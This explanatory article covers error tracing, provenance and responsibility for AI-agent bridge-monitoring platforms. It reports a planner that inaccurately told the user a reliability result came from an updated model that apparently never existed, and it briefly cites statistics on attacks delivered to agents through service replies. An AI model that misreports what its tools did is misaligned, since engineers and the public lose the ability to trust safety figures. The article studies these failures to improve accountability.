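This is only weak evidence that the Skeptic catches silent errors. The runs with placeholder constants never finished, so the solver's log already showed that something was wrong. The four completed runs that failed fit the growth law too poorly, but Manna and colleagues describe the grain growth in those runs as correct, so these failures may have been false alarms. A better test would give the Skeptic finished simulations with known mistakes and count how many it rejects.

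### Errors that pass every internal check

The grain-growth law shows what these tests leave out. If N is the number of grains, N₀ the number at the start and t the time, then

1/N − 1/N₀ = kt,

where k is proportional to how easily the boundaries between grains move. If the planner sets that mobility 20% too high, k will also be 20% too high. A graph of 1/N against time will still be a straight line, and the number of grains will still fall. The Skeptic would pass the run, although the metal would coarsen 20% too fast.

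A traffic load model can be wrong in the same way. Suppose every vehicle on a bridge is 10% heavier than the sensors record. The records are still complete, and each vehicle's axle weights still add up to its total weight. The support forces in the finite-element model balance the recorded loads, and the stresses converge as the mesh gets finer. Code that recalculates β from the stored values gets 2.91 again, although the true value is 2.29, as in the earlier example.

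The Monitor, the Judge and the Skeptic would all miss this error, because they compare the result with the platform's own data or with laws that hold for any traffic. A more capable language model would miss it too if it saw only those data. Detecting the error requires information from outside the calculation. Engineers could weigh a lorry on a static scale before it crosses the sensors, or measure how far the bridge sags under ordinary traffic. If the sag is 10% greater than the platform calculated, something is wrong, but the cause could be a load model that is too light or a bridge model that is too stiff.

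## Tracing a wrong result to the part that caused it

Suppose a platform reports β = 2.91 for a bridge, and engineers later find that the bridge is much less safe than that. Four kinds of error could have caused this, and the user can't tell them apart from the number alone. In a *data error*, the traffic records were wrong before any tool used them. In a *tool error*, the load tool built a bad model from good records. In a *setup error*, the planner ran the reliability calculation on the wrong bridge model. In a *reporting error*, the planner misstated what a tool returned.

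To tell these errors apart, an engineer needs a *provenance record*, a log of which tool, version, model and data produced each reported value. The engineer first compares the reply with the stored output of the last tool. If they differ, the planner made a reporting error. Next, the engineer compares each tool's inputs and settings with the user's request. A mismatch there points to a setup error. If both comparisons match, the fault is probably in the data or in a tool. To find out which, the engineer needs outside information, such as a new measurement of the traffic or a second program run on the same inputs.

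Without the record, the engineer can't make even the first comparison, and the suppliers of the data, tools and planner can each plausibly blame another.

### What the record must contain

| Item | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Tool name and version | Whether the result predates a bug fix |
| Model file and its fingerprint | Whether the tool used the original bridge model or an updated one |
| Input data before and after repair | Whether bad readings got through, or a repair replaced good ones |
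| Settings | Whether the planner chose an unsuitable method, as it did for the girder with β = 3.03 |
| Warnings | Whether a solver reported a problem that the reply left out |
| Uncertainty of each value | Whether the error is within the expected margin |
| Language model version, prompts and replies | Whether the planner changed between runs or misquoted a tool |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single stiffness value in a bridge model changes the code, so engineers can use it to tell apart different files with the same name.

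Ordinary code should write the record while the calculation runs. If the language model writes it afterwards, the record can contain the same mistakes as the reply.

The plan isn't enough either. In the SHM-Agents example that reports three frequencies, the plan specifies raw sensor data for the modal identification node, but the Allocate node sends it the repaired data, as the user had asked. An engineer who had only the plan would think the frequencies came from raw measurements. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes a workbench for AI-assisted research, notes more generally that a planned calculation may never have run, and that a check on one version of a file doesn't automatically apply to a later version.

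### Which bridge model gave β = 2.91

The SHM-Agents reliability example shows what can go wrong without such a record. The user asked for the structure's reliability "under the input uncertainty file" and didn't mention an updated model. The updated model first appears in the Architecture node's plan, whose only step is to calculate the reliability "using the updated finite element model". The Allocate node copied that phrase into its command. The reliability node returned β = 2.91 and a failure probability of 0.18% without naming any model. The final reply to the user included the statement that the calculation "has been conducted using the updated finite element model".

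The paper contains no sign of an update. The plan has no updating step, and none of the eight skill nodes updates models. Bao and colleagues' abstract lists model updating and damage identification among the tasks the platform performs, but their conclusion lists both as not yet implemented. Their discussion of this example describes what will be possible "once the finite element model updating algorithm has been developed". The status of damage identification is also unclear, because they list training a damage identification model among the steps the platform runs when an operator sets up a bridge.

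The paper doesn't show whether the reliability tool used the model that the operator uploaded or one that somebody had already updated by hand. The phrase may have come from the Architecture node's prompt, which includes sample tasks, since Bao and colleagues elsewhere describe reliability analysis as a sequence that includes updating. If so, 2.91 could be correct for the original model but wrongly described, which would be a reporting error.

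A fingerprint of the model file would identify which file produced the result. Since the tool uses a neural network trained on solver results, the record would also have to identify the model used for those training runs. The platform's data module stores each variable's name, description, storage location, type and shape. Those fields would help an engineer find the stored result, but they don't identify the model file that produced it.

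Another example has a smaller inconsistency, in which the Allocate node sends a command to the response calculation node but the printed answer comes from the "Fatigue calculation node". This may just be a typo in the paper, but a reader can't rule out that the wrong node ran.

### Provenance systems for AI agents

W3C PROV, the best-known standard for recording where results come from, represents a calculation as a network of data, the processes that used or generated them, and the people or programs responsible. In a bridge calculation, the result β = 2.91 would link back to one run of the reliability tool. That run would link to the model file and the load model, and the load model would link to the traffic records. An engineer could follow the links backwards from a suspicious result, or forwards from a faulty sensor to every result that depended on it.

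*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this standard to language-model agents. Its software stores each prompt and reply, the model's name and settings, and each tool's inputs and outputs. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code, and the software then captures the data whenever the tool runs.

The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each new layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible control decisions, a program scores them, and GPT-4o picks one. A bad choice can affect every later layer, so engineers need a record of the prompt, scores and sensor readings behind each choice to trace a flaw to its source. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the case shows how such a record would work, but not that it has found a real fault.

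The first version also has an important gap for engineering use. It stores only the agent's name and identifier, although the format has room for the model and tool versions. An engineer using it on a bridge platform couldn't tell whether a result came before or after a supplier fixed a bug.

Other formats could fill part of the gap. Workflow Run RO-Crate, for example, packages the record of a run with its inputs, outputs and code. The review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) concludes that AI platforms can build on such standards by adding information about models and decisions.

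The language model's version matters because the same request may produce a different plan later. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) lists random sampling, model updates and interactions with tools as causes of variation between runs. If the record contains the exact sequence of tool calls, an engineer can repeat the calculation without having the language model plan it again.

### Correcting one part and rerunning the rest

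A record can show that the load tool used faulty data, but not how much that changed β. An engineer can measure this with a *substitution test*, which involves replacing one component's output with a trusted value, rerunning everything after it and measuring the change in the result. In early work on this method, Nushi and colleagues (2017) had people correct the output of one component at a time in an image-captioning system, then checked how much the final captions improved.

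Substitution also works on chains of tasks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test called ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work. Much of the failure on later bugs therefore came from mistakes on earlier ones.

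Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about what caused an agent's failure needs a test of this kind, because one can't tell from a log whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They give an example from a collection of attacks on AI agents, in which 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through replies from online services. Since 84.6% of the classified test tasks delivered their attacks that way, the figure doesn't show a weakness in how agents treat such replies. Similarly, if 85% of all requests to a bridge platform use the load tool, its involvement in 85% of the wrong answers is no evidence against it.

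A fair rerun must differ from the original only in the corrected part, which is hard to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of a test environment, in which tools failed at random, in 24 states and compared the restored copies with the original run. The restored copies departed from the original in 9 states when the failure rate was 5% and in 20 when it was 20%, even though the saved files were identical. The files left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers restored that too, all 24 states matched. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have exposed the problem, because they all agreed.

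SHM-Agents has the same difficulty because it draws its half-hour of traffic at random. Suppose fatigue damage varies from one half-hour to the next with a standard deviation of 20%. If an engineer corrects the vehicle weights and also draws new traffic, the difference between the two damage values has a standard deviation of about 28%. That could easily hide the 33% increase in damage that a 10% increase in stress causes when the S-N slope is 3. If the engineer instead reruns the same vehicles with their weights raised by 10%, the full 33% increase appears.

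### Dividing an error between two tools

When two parts are wrong, the effect of correcting one can depend on whether the other is already correct. In the earlier reliability example, the platform reported β = 2.91. Suppose the true load is 10% above the load model's estimate and the true strength is 5% below the strength model's, with the same relative scatter as before. An engineer who knew the true values could run the calculation for all four combinations of estimated and true load and strength.

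| Load | Strength | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | As reported | 2.91 | 0.18% |
| Corrected | As reported | 2.29 | 1.09% |
| As reported | Corrected | 2.58 | 0.49% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 1.95 | 2.53% |

Correcting both errors lowers β by 0.95. Using unrounded values, correcting the load lowers β by 0.61 if the engineer does it first and by 0.63 if the strength is already correct. Correcting the strength lowers it by 0.33 or 0.34, depending on the order. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each part's effect over all the orders of correction. This gives about 0.62 for the load model and 0.33 for the strength model, or roughly 65% and 35% of the drop.

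The order of the corrections barely affects β but greatly affects the failure probability. Correcting the load adds 0.9 percentage points if it comes first and 2.0 if it comes second, while correcting the strength adds 0.3 if first and 1.4 if second. An engineer who tested each correction separately and added the effects would explain only about half of the increase. The Shapley values, 1.5 points for the load and 0.9 for the strength, add up to the whole increase.

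When errors cancel, they can't be expressed as percentages of the total error. In the steel bracket test, the agents got both the arm length and the thickness wrong, but their deflection of 7.5 mm was right by the beam formula. The Shapley value is +4.3 mm for correcting the length and −4.3 mm for correcting the thickness. Because the total error is zero, neither mistake has a percentage share of it, although each would matter in another calculation.

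The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of suspect parts. Testing every combination takes four runs for two parts and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for ten. This may be practical with a fast neural network, but not with a finite-element model that takes an hour to run.

### When nobody knows the true value

All of this requires trusted values to substitute, which the engineer often lacks for a real bridge. Weighing a sample of lorries on a static scale would give a good check on the load model. But nobody can measure the strength of a whole bridge without breaking it, and samples of its steel or concrete show the strength at only a few points.

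In the example, an engineer who could correct only the load would get β = 2.29 and might think the problem solved, but the true failure probability would be more than twice the probability implied by that β. The load correction would also be uncertain. If the weighing showed only that the true load was 8% to 12% higher, β could be anywhere from 2.18 to 2.41.

The engineer can still substitute a range of plausible strengths and see how much β changes. This shows which part to check more closely, but it doesn't identify which part was wrong.

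### Asking a language model to find the faulty step

Because reruns take time and need trusted values, researchers have also tried giving the log to a language model to find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks from multi-agent systems. The language model has to name the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best accuracies in that first paper were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

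*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a log in which one agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, and another compared it with a second ranking at step 16 but overlooked a film. The system then answered that the lists shared five films instead of six. The decisive error is step 16, because the ranking retrieved at step 12 was correct.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used substitution to create training data for this task. A language model given the right answer corrected one action at a time, starting with the first, and the system reran the remaining steps after each correction until the task succeeded. They also inserted errors into successful runs. They then trained a small model on more than 2,000 logs labelled in these ways. It found the decisive step in 42.9% of the shorter Who&When logs when given the right answer and 37.3% without it. On the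 longer logs, it found the step in 20.7% of cases either way.

Newer general-purpose models do better without special training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other recent models directly which step caused the failure. The models found the step in 43–52% of the shorter logs and 25–39% of the longer ones.

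The best recent methods first work out which steps used which earlier results. DeFA maps these links across the whole log, while CoLFA (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in the original Who&When paper | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CoLFA | Who&When | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
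| DeFA | Who&When Pro (300 logs) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| CoLFA | LongRCA (1,140 logs) | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The 80.3% comes from Who&When Pro, an easier test. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the test's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the runs that then failed. A language model that read the whole log found the faulty step 69.7% of the time on this test and 17.9% of the time on the original Who&When. LongRCA is probably closer to a complicated engineering job, since its logs average 156 steps. CoLFA did worse there partly because of the length, and perhaps also because it had the right answers for Who&When but not for LongRCA. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that people diagnosing real failures often don't have the right answer.

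Even the best method misses the decisive step in nearly half of the original Who&When logs. A provenance record would probably help, because it contains the links that DeFA and CoLFA have to reconstruct from text.

The log of a bridge calculation contains no evidence that a sensor was badly calibrated, for the same reason that the error passes a platform's internal checks. In the film example, a careful reader could find the mistake because the log contained the correct table.

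### Why a causal share is not a share of fault

Suppose a strain gauge fails and the platform's fault check misses it. If the check had worked, the platform would have used a good neighbouring gauge instead. Correcting either the gauge or the check would remove the whole error, so the Shapley value assigns half to each. But the gauge created the error, while the check only failed to stop it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes the earliest step at which something went wrong from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

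The shares also leave out what people knew and what they had agreed to check, which both matter when lawyers use such records. In the reliability example, the load model caused about 65% of the drop in β. Its sensors might have passed a proper calibration the week before and then drifted without warning, while the 5% error in strength might have arisen because an engineer ignored tests on concrete samples from the bridge. Most people would then blame the engineer more, although the strength error caused only about a third of the drop.

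## The engineer who signs and the case for sharing responsibility

The engineering profession already holds the engineer who signs the work responsible for wrong results. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) applies this rule to AI. Under the policy, civil engineers remain responsible for their projects and for public safety because AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace an engineer's training and judgement.

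US engineers approve a document by sealing it, and they may seal only work done under their *responsible charge*. The model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in their development is not enough.

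### An engineer who checked the report but not the drawings

NSPE's ethics board applied the rule to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. "Engineer A" had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired, so Engineer A used AI software for both jobs. One of the programs, a drafting tool, was new to the market.

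Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the drawings only a quick look. The client then found that the drawings had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features required by local regulations.

The ethics board found that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control, much as if an intern had drafted it, but criticised Engineer A for uploading the client's information without permission and for omitting technical citations. It accepted the use of an AI tool for the drawings but found that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without keeping responsible charge. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although the board favoured disclosure when AI does a large part of the work.

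Even a careful check of the finished drawings might not have met NSPE's definition, because the engineer also has to take part in developing the design. The ethics board compares using AI to directing an intern, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints before the work starts and then challenges the recommendations. An engineer who asks a platform for a bridge's reliability and copies the answer into a report has not set guidelines or constraints, or challenged the answer.

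### What newer guidance adds

NCEES adopted a statement on AI in 2025, and the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees in January 2026 as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*. Under the statement, engineers must check AI outputs independently before using them and should document the methods, data sources and assumptions. Idaho has not made the statement law.

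The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is stricter. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to verify the input data, keep comprehensive records and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. According to *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation from the same board, an engineer has to prove they were in responsible charge if anyone doubts it.

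That could be a lot of work for a reliability calculation. To reproduce the SHM-Agents failure probability of 0.18% without the platform's neural network, an engineer could run the finite-element model directly on random samples. Keeping the standard error to 10% of the probability P would require about (1 − P)/(0.1² × P) = 55,000 runs. At one minute each, they would take more than five weeks on one computer. Faster methods need far fewer runs, but one of them produced the wrong β of 3.03 for the girder described earlier.

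In the UK, the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* makes whoever used a language model responsible for the quality of the work. For the more demanding independent checks on UK roads and bridges, it advises the designer to record which language model was used and the checker to avoid any tool built on the same one, because the two tools might have the same blind spots. Many companies' own AI tools are commercial models under another name, so firms need to find out what theirs are built on. In *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, the Institution asks firms whether their engineers understand how AI tools produce their outputs, since civil engineering degrees don't usually teach the algorithms.

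Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) also leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer. The 21 people interviewed for the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study by the research arm of a US association of engineering firms, took the same view. They included clients, insurers, lawyers, software vendors and licensing officials. They were chosen for their experience with AI, so their agreement doesn't show what the whole profession thinks.

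Firms' practice varies more than the guidance does. The foundation of NCSEA, a US council of structural engineers' associations, has published a sample AI policy for firms to adapt. It found that some firms ban AI and others strongly encourage it. Employees often use personal chatbots when their firm has no clear policy.

### The case for one responsible engineer

Under this rule, everyone knows in advance who is responsible. A bridge owner or an injured driver doesn't have to work out which of a dozen companies wrote the faulty code, because one named engineer has accepted responsibility for the result. That engineer has passed exams, can refuse to sign, and usually has professional insurance through the firm. If responsibility were spread over everyone involved, each person might assume that someone else had checked the work.

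The rule has also survived earlier changes in technology. Around 1990, NSPE's ethics board decided that engineers could seal documents prepared with computer-aided design systems, provided that they or people under their direction did the work. In a 1998 case, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised with the words "never designed a highway before? No problem" and began offering design services without relevant experience. The board found this unethical but did not object to the technology itself. Many of the ACEC Research Institute's interviewees see AI the same way, as another tool, like structural analysis software, whose results an engineer must check.

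The comparison with analysis software is weaker for a platform that plans its own calculations, because it may make choices that engineers make themselves when they use ordinary software.

Licensing boards also rarely impose their harshest penalties. Florida's board renewed 41,603 licences in the 2024–25 fiscal year, suspended two and revoked none. This may mean that most engineers follow the rules, but it could also mean that poor supervision is rarely discovered unless something goes wrong.

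### Whether one engineer can know enough

Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that people deserve blame only for what they could control and knew or should have known. An engineer who signs a platform's result may meet neither condition. Bao and colleagues list ten kinds of calculation in their abstract, from signal processing to fatigue estimation. Few engineers are expert in all ten, and fewer still could also judge how GPT-4o plans a calculation. In *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025), Raybon asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. Florida law nevertheless lets only a licensed engineer in responsible charge take responsibility for engineering work.

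A defender of the rule can reply that nobody forces the engineer to sign. An engineer who seals a result without understanding it has chosen that risk and can fairly be blamed for it. Engineers can also divide the work. In North Carolina, two or more professionals may certify the same work if each notes under the seal which part he or she is responsible for. A reliability specialist could sign for β and a bridge engineer for the finite-element model. But this only helps if each specialist can get enough information about the tools to judge them.

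*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes blame for a past failure from a continuing duty to explain one's decisions to people who can ask questions and impose consequences. An engineer can be responsible in the second sense without being to blame for every hidden error. The professional rule is therefore easier to defend as a duty to explain and put things right than as a claim that every error is the engineer's fault.

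### Responsibility spread across many companies

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four barriers to holding anyone accountable for computer failures. The first is *many hands*. When many people contribute to a system, there may be no single person who both caused the harm and was at fault. The others are the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of claiming ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, return to these barriers and find that machine learning adds new difficulties.

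The professional rule is one solution to the problem of many hands, because it determines who is responsible before anything goes wrong. But it can leave too little responsibility with the other contributors. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left confused pilots to fly the plane by hand.

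The comparison with pilots has limits, since they had only minutes to react and could not walk away. An engineer normally has days or weeks, and can ask for more information or refuse to sign. Still, refusing isn't always easy when a client expects the speed and low price that the platform was supposed to provide.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the idea of many hands from people in one organisation to chains of companies. One company might supply a language model, another the tools and a third the platform. Each can see only a few links up or down the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the *accountability horizon*. An engineer may know who sold the platform but not who trained its fatigue network or on what data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that researchers have also documented few of the relationships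 between companies.

Widder and Nafus found a related problem when they interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their role or their power to address. Because they worked on separate modules, they often saw preventing harm as a job for whoever came before or after them in the chain. If a platform's developers think the same way, a tool maker may expect them to check that the tool suits the bridge, while they expect the engineer who signs to do it.

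A defender of the single-engineer rule could answer that this is why somebody at the end of the chain must take responsibility for everything. But that person can pass on good information only if the suppliers provide it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The proposal would add duties for suppliers without reducing those of the user. This is possible because responsibility, unlike the Shapley shares of an error, doesn't have to add up to 100%. The drawback is that people can argue for years about what each party knew.

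Engineers already share responsibility for materials with their suppliers. A bridge designer chooses a grade of steel and checks that it suits the design, but relies on the steel mill's test certificate for the strength of each batch. If the certificate is false, the mill is responsible for that. A tool maker could similarly certify how accurate its tool is and for which bridges, although that is harder to establish than the strength of a steel sample.

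### Licensing the people who build the platform

NSPE wants to extend professional standards to the people who make AI systems. Its *Position Statement No. 03-1774—Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered those who design, develop or oversee systems that directly affect public safety. The current wording adds those who deploy them, and would hold all of these people to the standards of professional engineering licensure. NSPE also advised the US standards agency NIST that a licensed engineer or similarly certified person should take part in AI development, with the authority to approve or reject a project's methods.

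This would help with the accountability horizon, because a named person inside the company could see how a tool works and stop its release. It would also give that person a professional reason to resist commercial pressure.

One objection is that many US engineers don't need a licence today. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* explains that state laws exempt some engineers and organisations, and that NSPE wants to abolish these exemptions. It is also unclear which developers the phrase "direct impact on public safety" covers. It probably covers the developer of a bridge-monitoring platform, but OpenAI built GPT-4o for general use and may not know that anyone is using it to plan fatigue calculations. Finally, a licence shows only that a person is competent, so a licensed developer would still have to test whether a particular neural network is accurate.

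### How signatures and peer review failed in Miami

*Responsible AI in structural engineering* (Plevris and Hosamo, 2025) explores such questions through eight fictional cases, including one on accountability in AI-driven structural monitoring. A bridge collapse in Florida is a real test of signatures and peer review, although it didn't involve AI.

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished 53-metre concrete footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami fell onto a road that was partly open to traffic, killing six people and injuring ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* (2019), traces the collapse to a joint at the north end, where a sloping concrete member met the deck. The member pushed sideways on the joint, and friction and steel bars had to stop it from sliding.

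The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had four computer models of the bridge. The two it used to design the joints gave a sliding force of just under 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force, or about 4.45 kilonewtons). Another gave about 2,000 kips. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each analysed the bridge with different software and got between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. FIGG's design force was therefore about 46% too low.

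FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength. Weight pressing down on the joint increases friction, and FIGG multiplied this weight by 1.25. Designers normally use that factor to allow for a structure being heavier than expected, but here extra weight made the joint look stronger. Partly for this reason, FIGG's strength estimate was about 20% higher than the Highway Administration's. Together, the two errors made the ratio of strength to force about 2.2 times too high (1.2/0.54). Sleipner's designers had made the same two errors.

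The NTSB could not determine why FIGG used the lower forces. According to ENR (2019), a construction magazine, one FIGG engineer told investigators that the team had expected the software that produced those forces to represent the joint better. FIGG's calculations also contained too little detail for the Highway Administration to find out exactly why the forces were wrong, even though the software was conventional and the engineers were named.

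Florida required an independent firm to verify the design with different software. FIGG hired Louis Berger, which first bid $110,000 for a review that included the joints, then agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks instead of ten. Its engineer modelled the finished bridge as a whole but did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. He later told investigators that the agreed budget and time had not allowed for those analyses.

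Louis Berger nevertheless sealed letters certifying that it had independently verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. It didn't have the state's qualification for this type of review, but the state's website wrongly listed it as qualified and officials did not check. According to ENR, Louis Berger responded that its contract limited it to a review specified by FIGG. FIGG disputed the NTSB's findings and blamed the contractor, among others, for not roughening the concrete at the joint. The NTSB concluded that the joint would have been too weak even with roughened concrete.

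A different company did the peer review using a different program, so the review had the independence that the Institution of Structural Engineers wants when language models are involved. That didn't help, because the reviewer never analysed the joint that failed. An independent check of β could fail in the same way if the checker reran the reliability calculation but accepted the platform's traffic loads.

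The days before the collapse provide the best argument for giving one person clear responsibility, because several organisations could have acted but each left it to the others. Large cracks were growing at the joint, and everyone involved in the design, construction and oversight knew about them. *NTSB's FIU Bridge Collapse Investigation Finds Many Problems*, another ENR article, reports the official findings that neither the university nor any of the three companies managing the work declared the cracks unacceptable, and that nobody closed the road. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "everyone shares a piece of this accident".

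Elish's moral crumple zone doesn't fit FIGG's engineers well, because they controlled the models and already had a result that would have led to a stronger joint. An engineer using a platform might not get the chance to see such a result. If a planner ran four models and reported only the lowest force, the engineer would never learn that another model had predicted twice that force.

### Who would answer for β = 2.91

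If a platform gives an engineer a β of 2.91 for a bridge, the three positions would require different things of the engineer and the companies involved.

| Position | Engineer | Platform maker | Tool maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone is responsible | Helps set up the calculation, checks it independently and decides what to do about the bridge | No duty under the professional rule | No duty under the professional rule |
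| Everyone is responsible for what they knew, controlled and could have prevented | Has the same duties | Answers for the planner's choices, for keeping a record and for passing on warnings | Answers for testing the tool and stating its domain of validity |
| NSPE's licensing position | Has the same duties | Has its developers meet licensing standards | Does the same if the tool directly affects public safety |

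Under the professional rule, an engineer who had only received the number could not seal it, even if it were correct. The engineer would first have to confirm which bridge model the platform had used, approve the definition of failure and the probability distributions, and check the result by another method.

The engineer also could not discard the number just because it was hard to verify. A β of 2.91 is well below the European reference value of 3.8. An existing bridge may have a lower target, but if the number is right, people could be in danger. The engineer's duty to protect the public would require them to investigate and, if necessary, warn the owner.

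If responsibility is shared, it matters where the error came from. In the earlier case, where traffic loads were 10% higher than recorded, the engineer could have found the error by having some lorries weighed, whereas the maker of the reliability tool had no way of knowing. The planner's unsupported statement that it had used "the updated finite element model" would be the platform maker's responsibility, although a careful engineer should have asked for evidence of the update.

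An error inside the reliability tool's neural network, by contrast, is much easier for the tool maker to find than for the engineer. In the earlier example, a network that misclassified one sample in a thousand raised β from 2.91 to 3.16. The tool maker could find such an error before release by comparing the network with direct solver runs, while the engineer might need tens of thousands of runs to find it afterwards. It therefore makes little sense to hold only the engineer responsible for it.

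The most convincing arrangement combines the first two positions. The engineer stays responsible for the decision about the bridge, and the makers become responsible for information that only they can reasonably provide. If a tool maker doesn't supply an accuracy figure, the engineer should verify the result independently or not rely on it. NSPE's proposal would add a named person at each company to answer questions, but this would be of limited use without published test results.

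Professional bodies can't bring about shared responsibility by themselves. A licensing board can discipline an engineer who seals a result without checking it, but it has little power over a software company that doesn't offer engineering services. Whether the makers of platforms and tools are held responsible for their errors therefore depends mostly on contracts and the law.

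## Liability of platform makers and tool makers

Suppose a company sells a monitoring platform to the owner of a toll bridge. The platform's load tool comes from a small software firm, and a mistake in its code makes the tool treat every vehicle as 10% lighter than it is. The owner restricts traffic if β falls below 2.5. As in the earlier example, the platform reports 2.91 when the true value is 2.29, so the owner's engineer approves another year of full traffic. Part of the deck then gives way. The collapse injures a driver, destroys the driver's family car and a haulage company's lorry, and leaves the owner with a repair bill and no toll income.

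Companies that dealt with one another share their losses largely according to their contracts. The driver has no contract with anyone who worked on the calculation, so has to rely on negligence law, which requires proof that somebody was careless, or on product liability law, which may not require it.

### What software licences leave to the user

Software makers usually limit what a customer can recover if a program is wrong. Computers and Structures, which makes the analysis packages SAP2000 and CSiBridge, states in its manuals that "no warranty is expressed or implied" on their accuracy and that the engineer "must independently verify the results". Autodesk, whose programs include Robot Structural Analysis, has used licence terms that describe its software as no substitute for professional judgement or independent testing and cap its liability at what the customer paid. MOOSE, the open-source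 program from the earlier tests of setup errors, is released under the GNU Lesser General Public License, which offers no warranty and leaves "the entire risk as to the quality and performance" with the user.

US courts have enforced licence terms that cap a software maker's liability. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor blamed a bug in Timberline's bidding program for a bid that was $1.95 million too low. Washington State's Supreme Court upheld the licence's cap, so the contractor could recover no more than the price of the software.

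In the bridge case, suppose the owner loses €5 million, and its contract with the platform maker caps liability at the annual fee of €200,000. The platform maker pays €20,000 a year for the load tool, under a licence that also caps liability at the annual fee. If the courts enforce both caps, the owner bears €4.8 million of the loss, the platform maker €180,000, and the tool maker, whose mistake led to the loss, €20,000. If the engineer is an outside consultant, the owner could try to recover more from the engineer's firm, but that contract may also have a cap.

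Liability caps aren't always enforceable. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable. A cap also generally binds only the parties to the contract, so it wouldn't limit the driver's claim.

A large owner can negotiate better terms, such as an indemnity, in which the platform maker promises to reimburse the owner if an injured person sues. An indemnity is useful only if the platform maker has the money or insurance to pay.

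### When the EU's new product liability rules apply

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took care. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products placed on the market after 9 December, and the 1985 rules covered only those placed on the market before that day, so neither would have covered a platform first sold on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026, corrected the date.

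Which rules apply depends on when the platform went on sale, not on when the deck gave way. An older platform stays under the 1985 rules, which left room for dispute about whether software was a product. A later update can bring it under the new rules if the update is a "substantial modification", for example one that changes the platform's performance in a way that increases the risk and that the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee.

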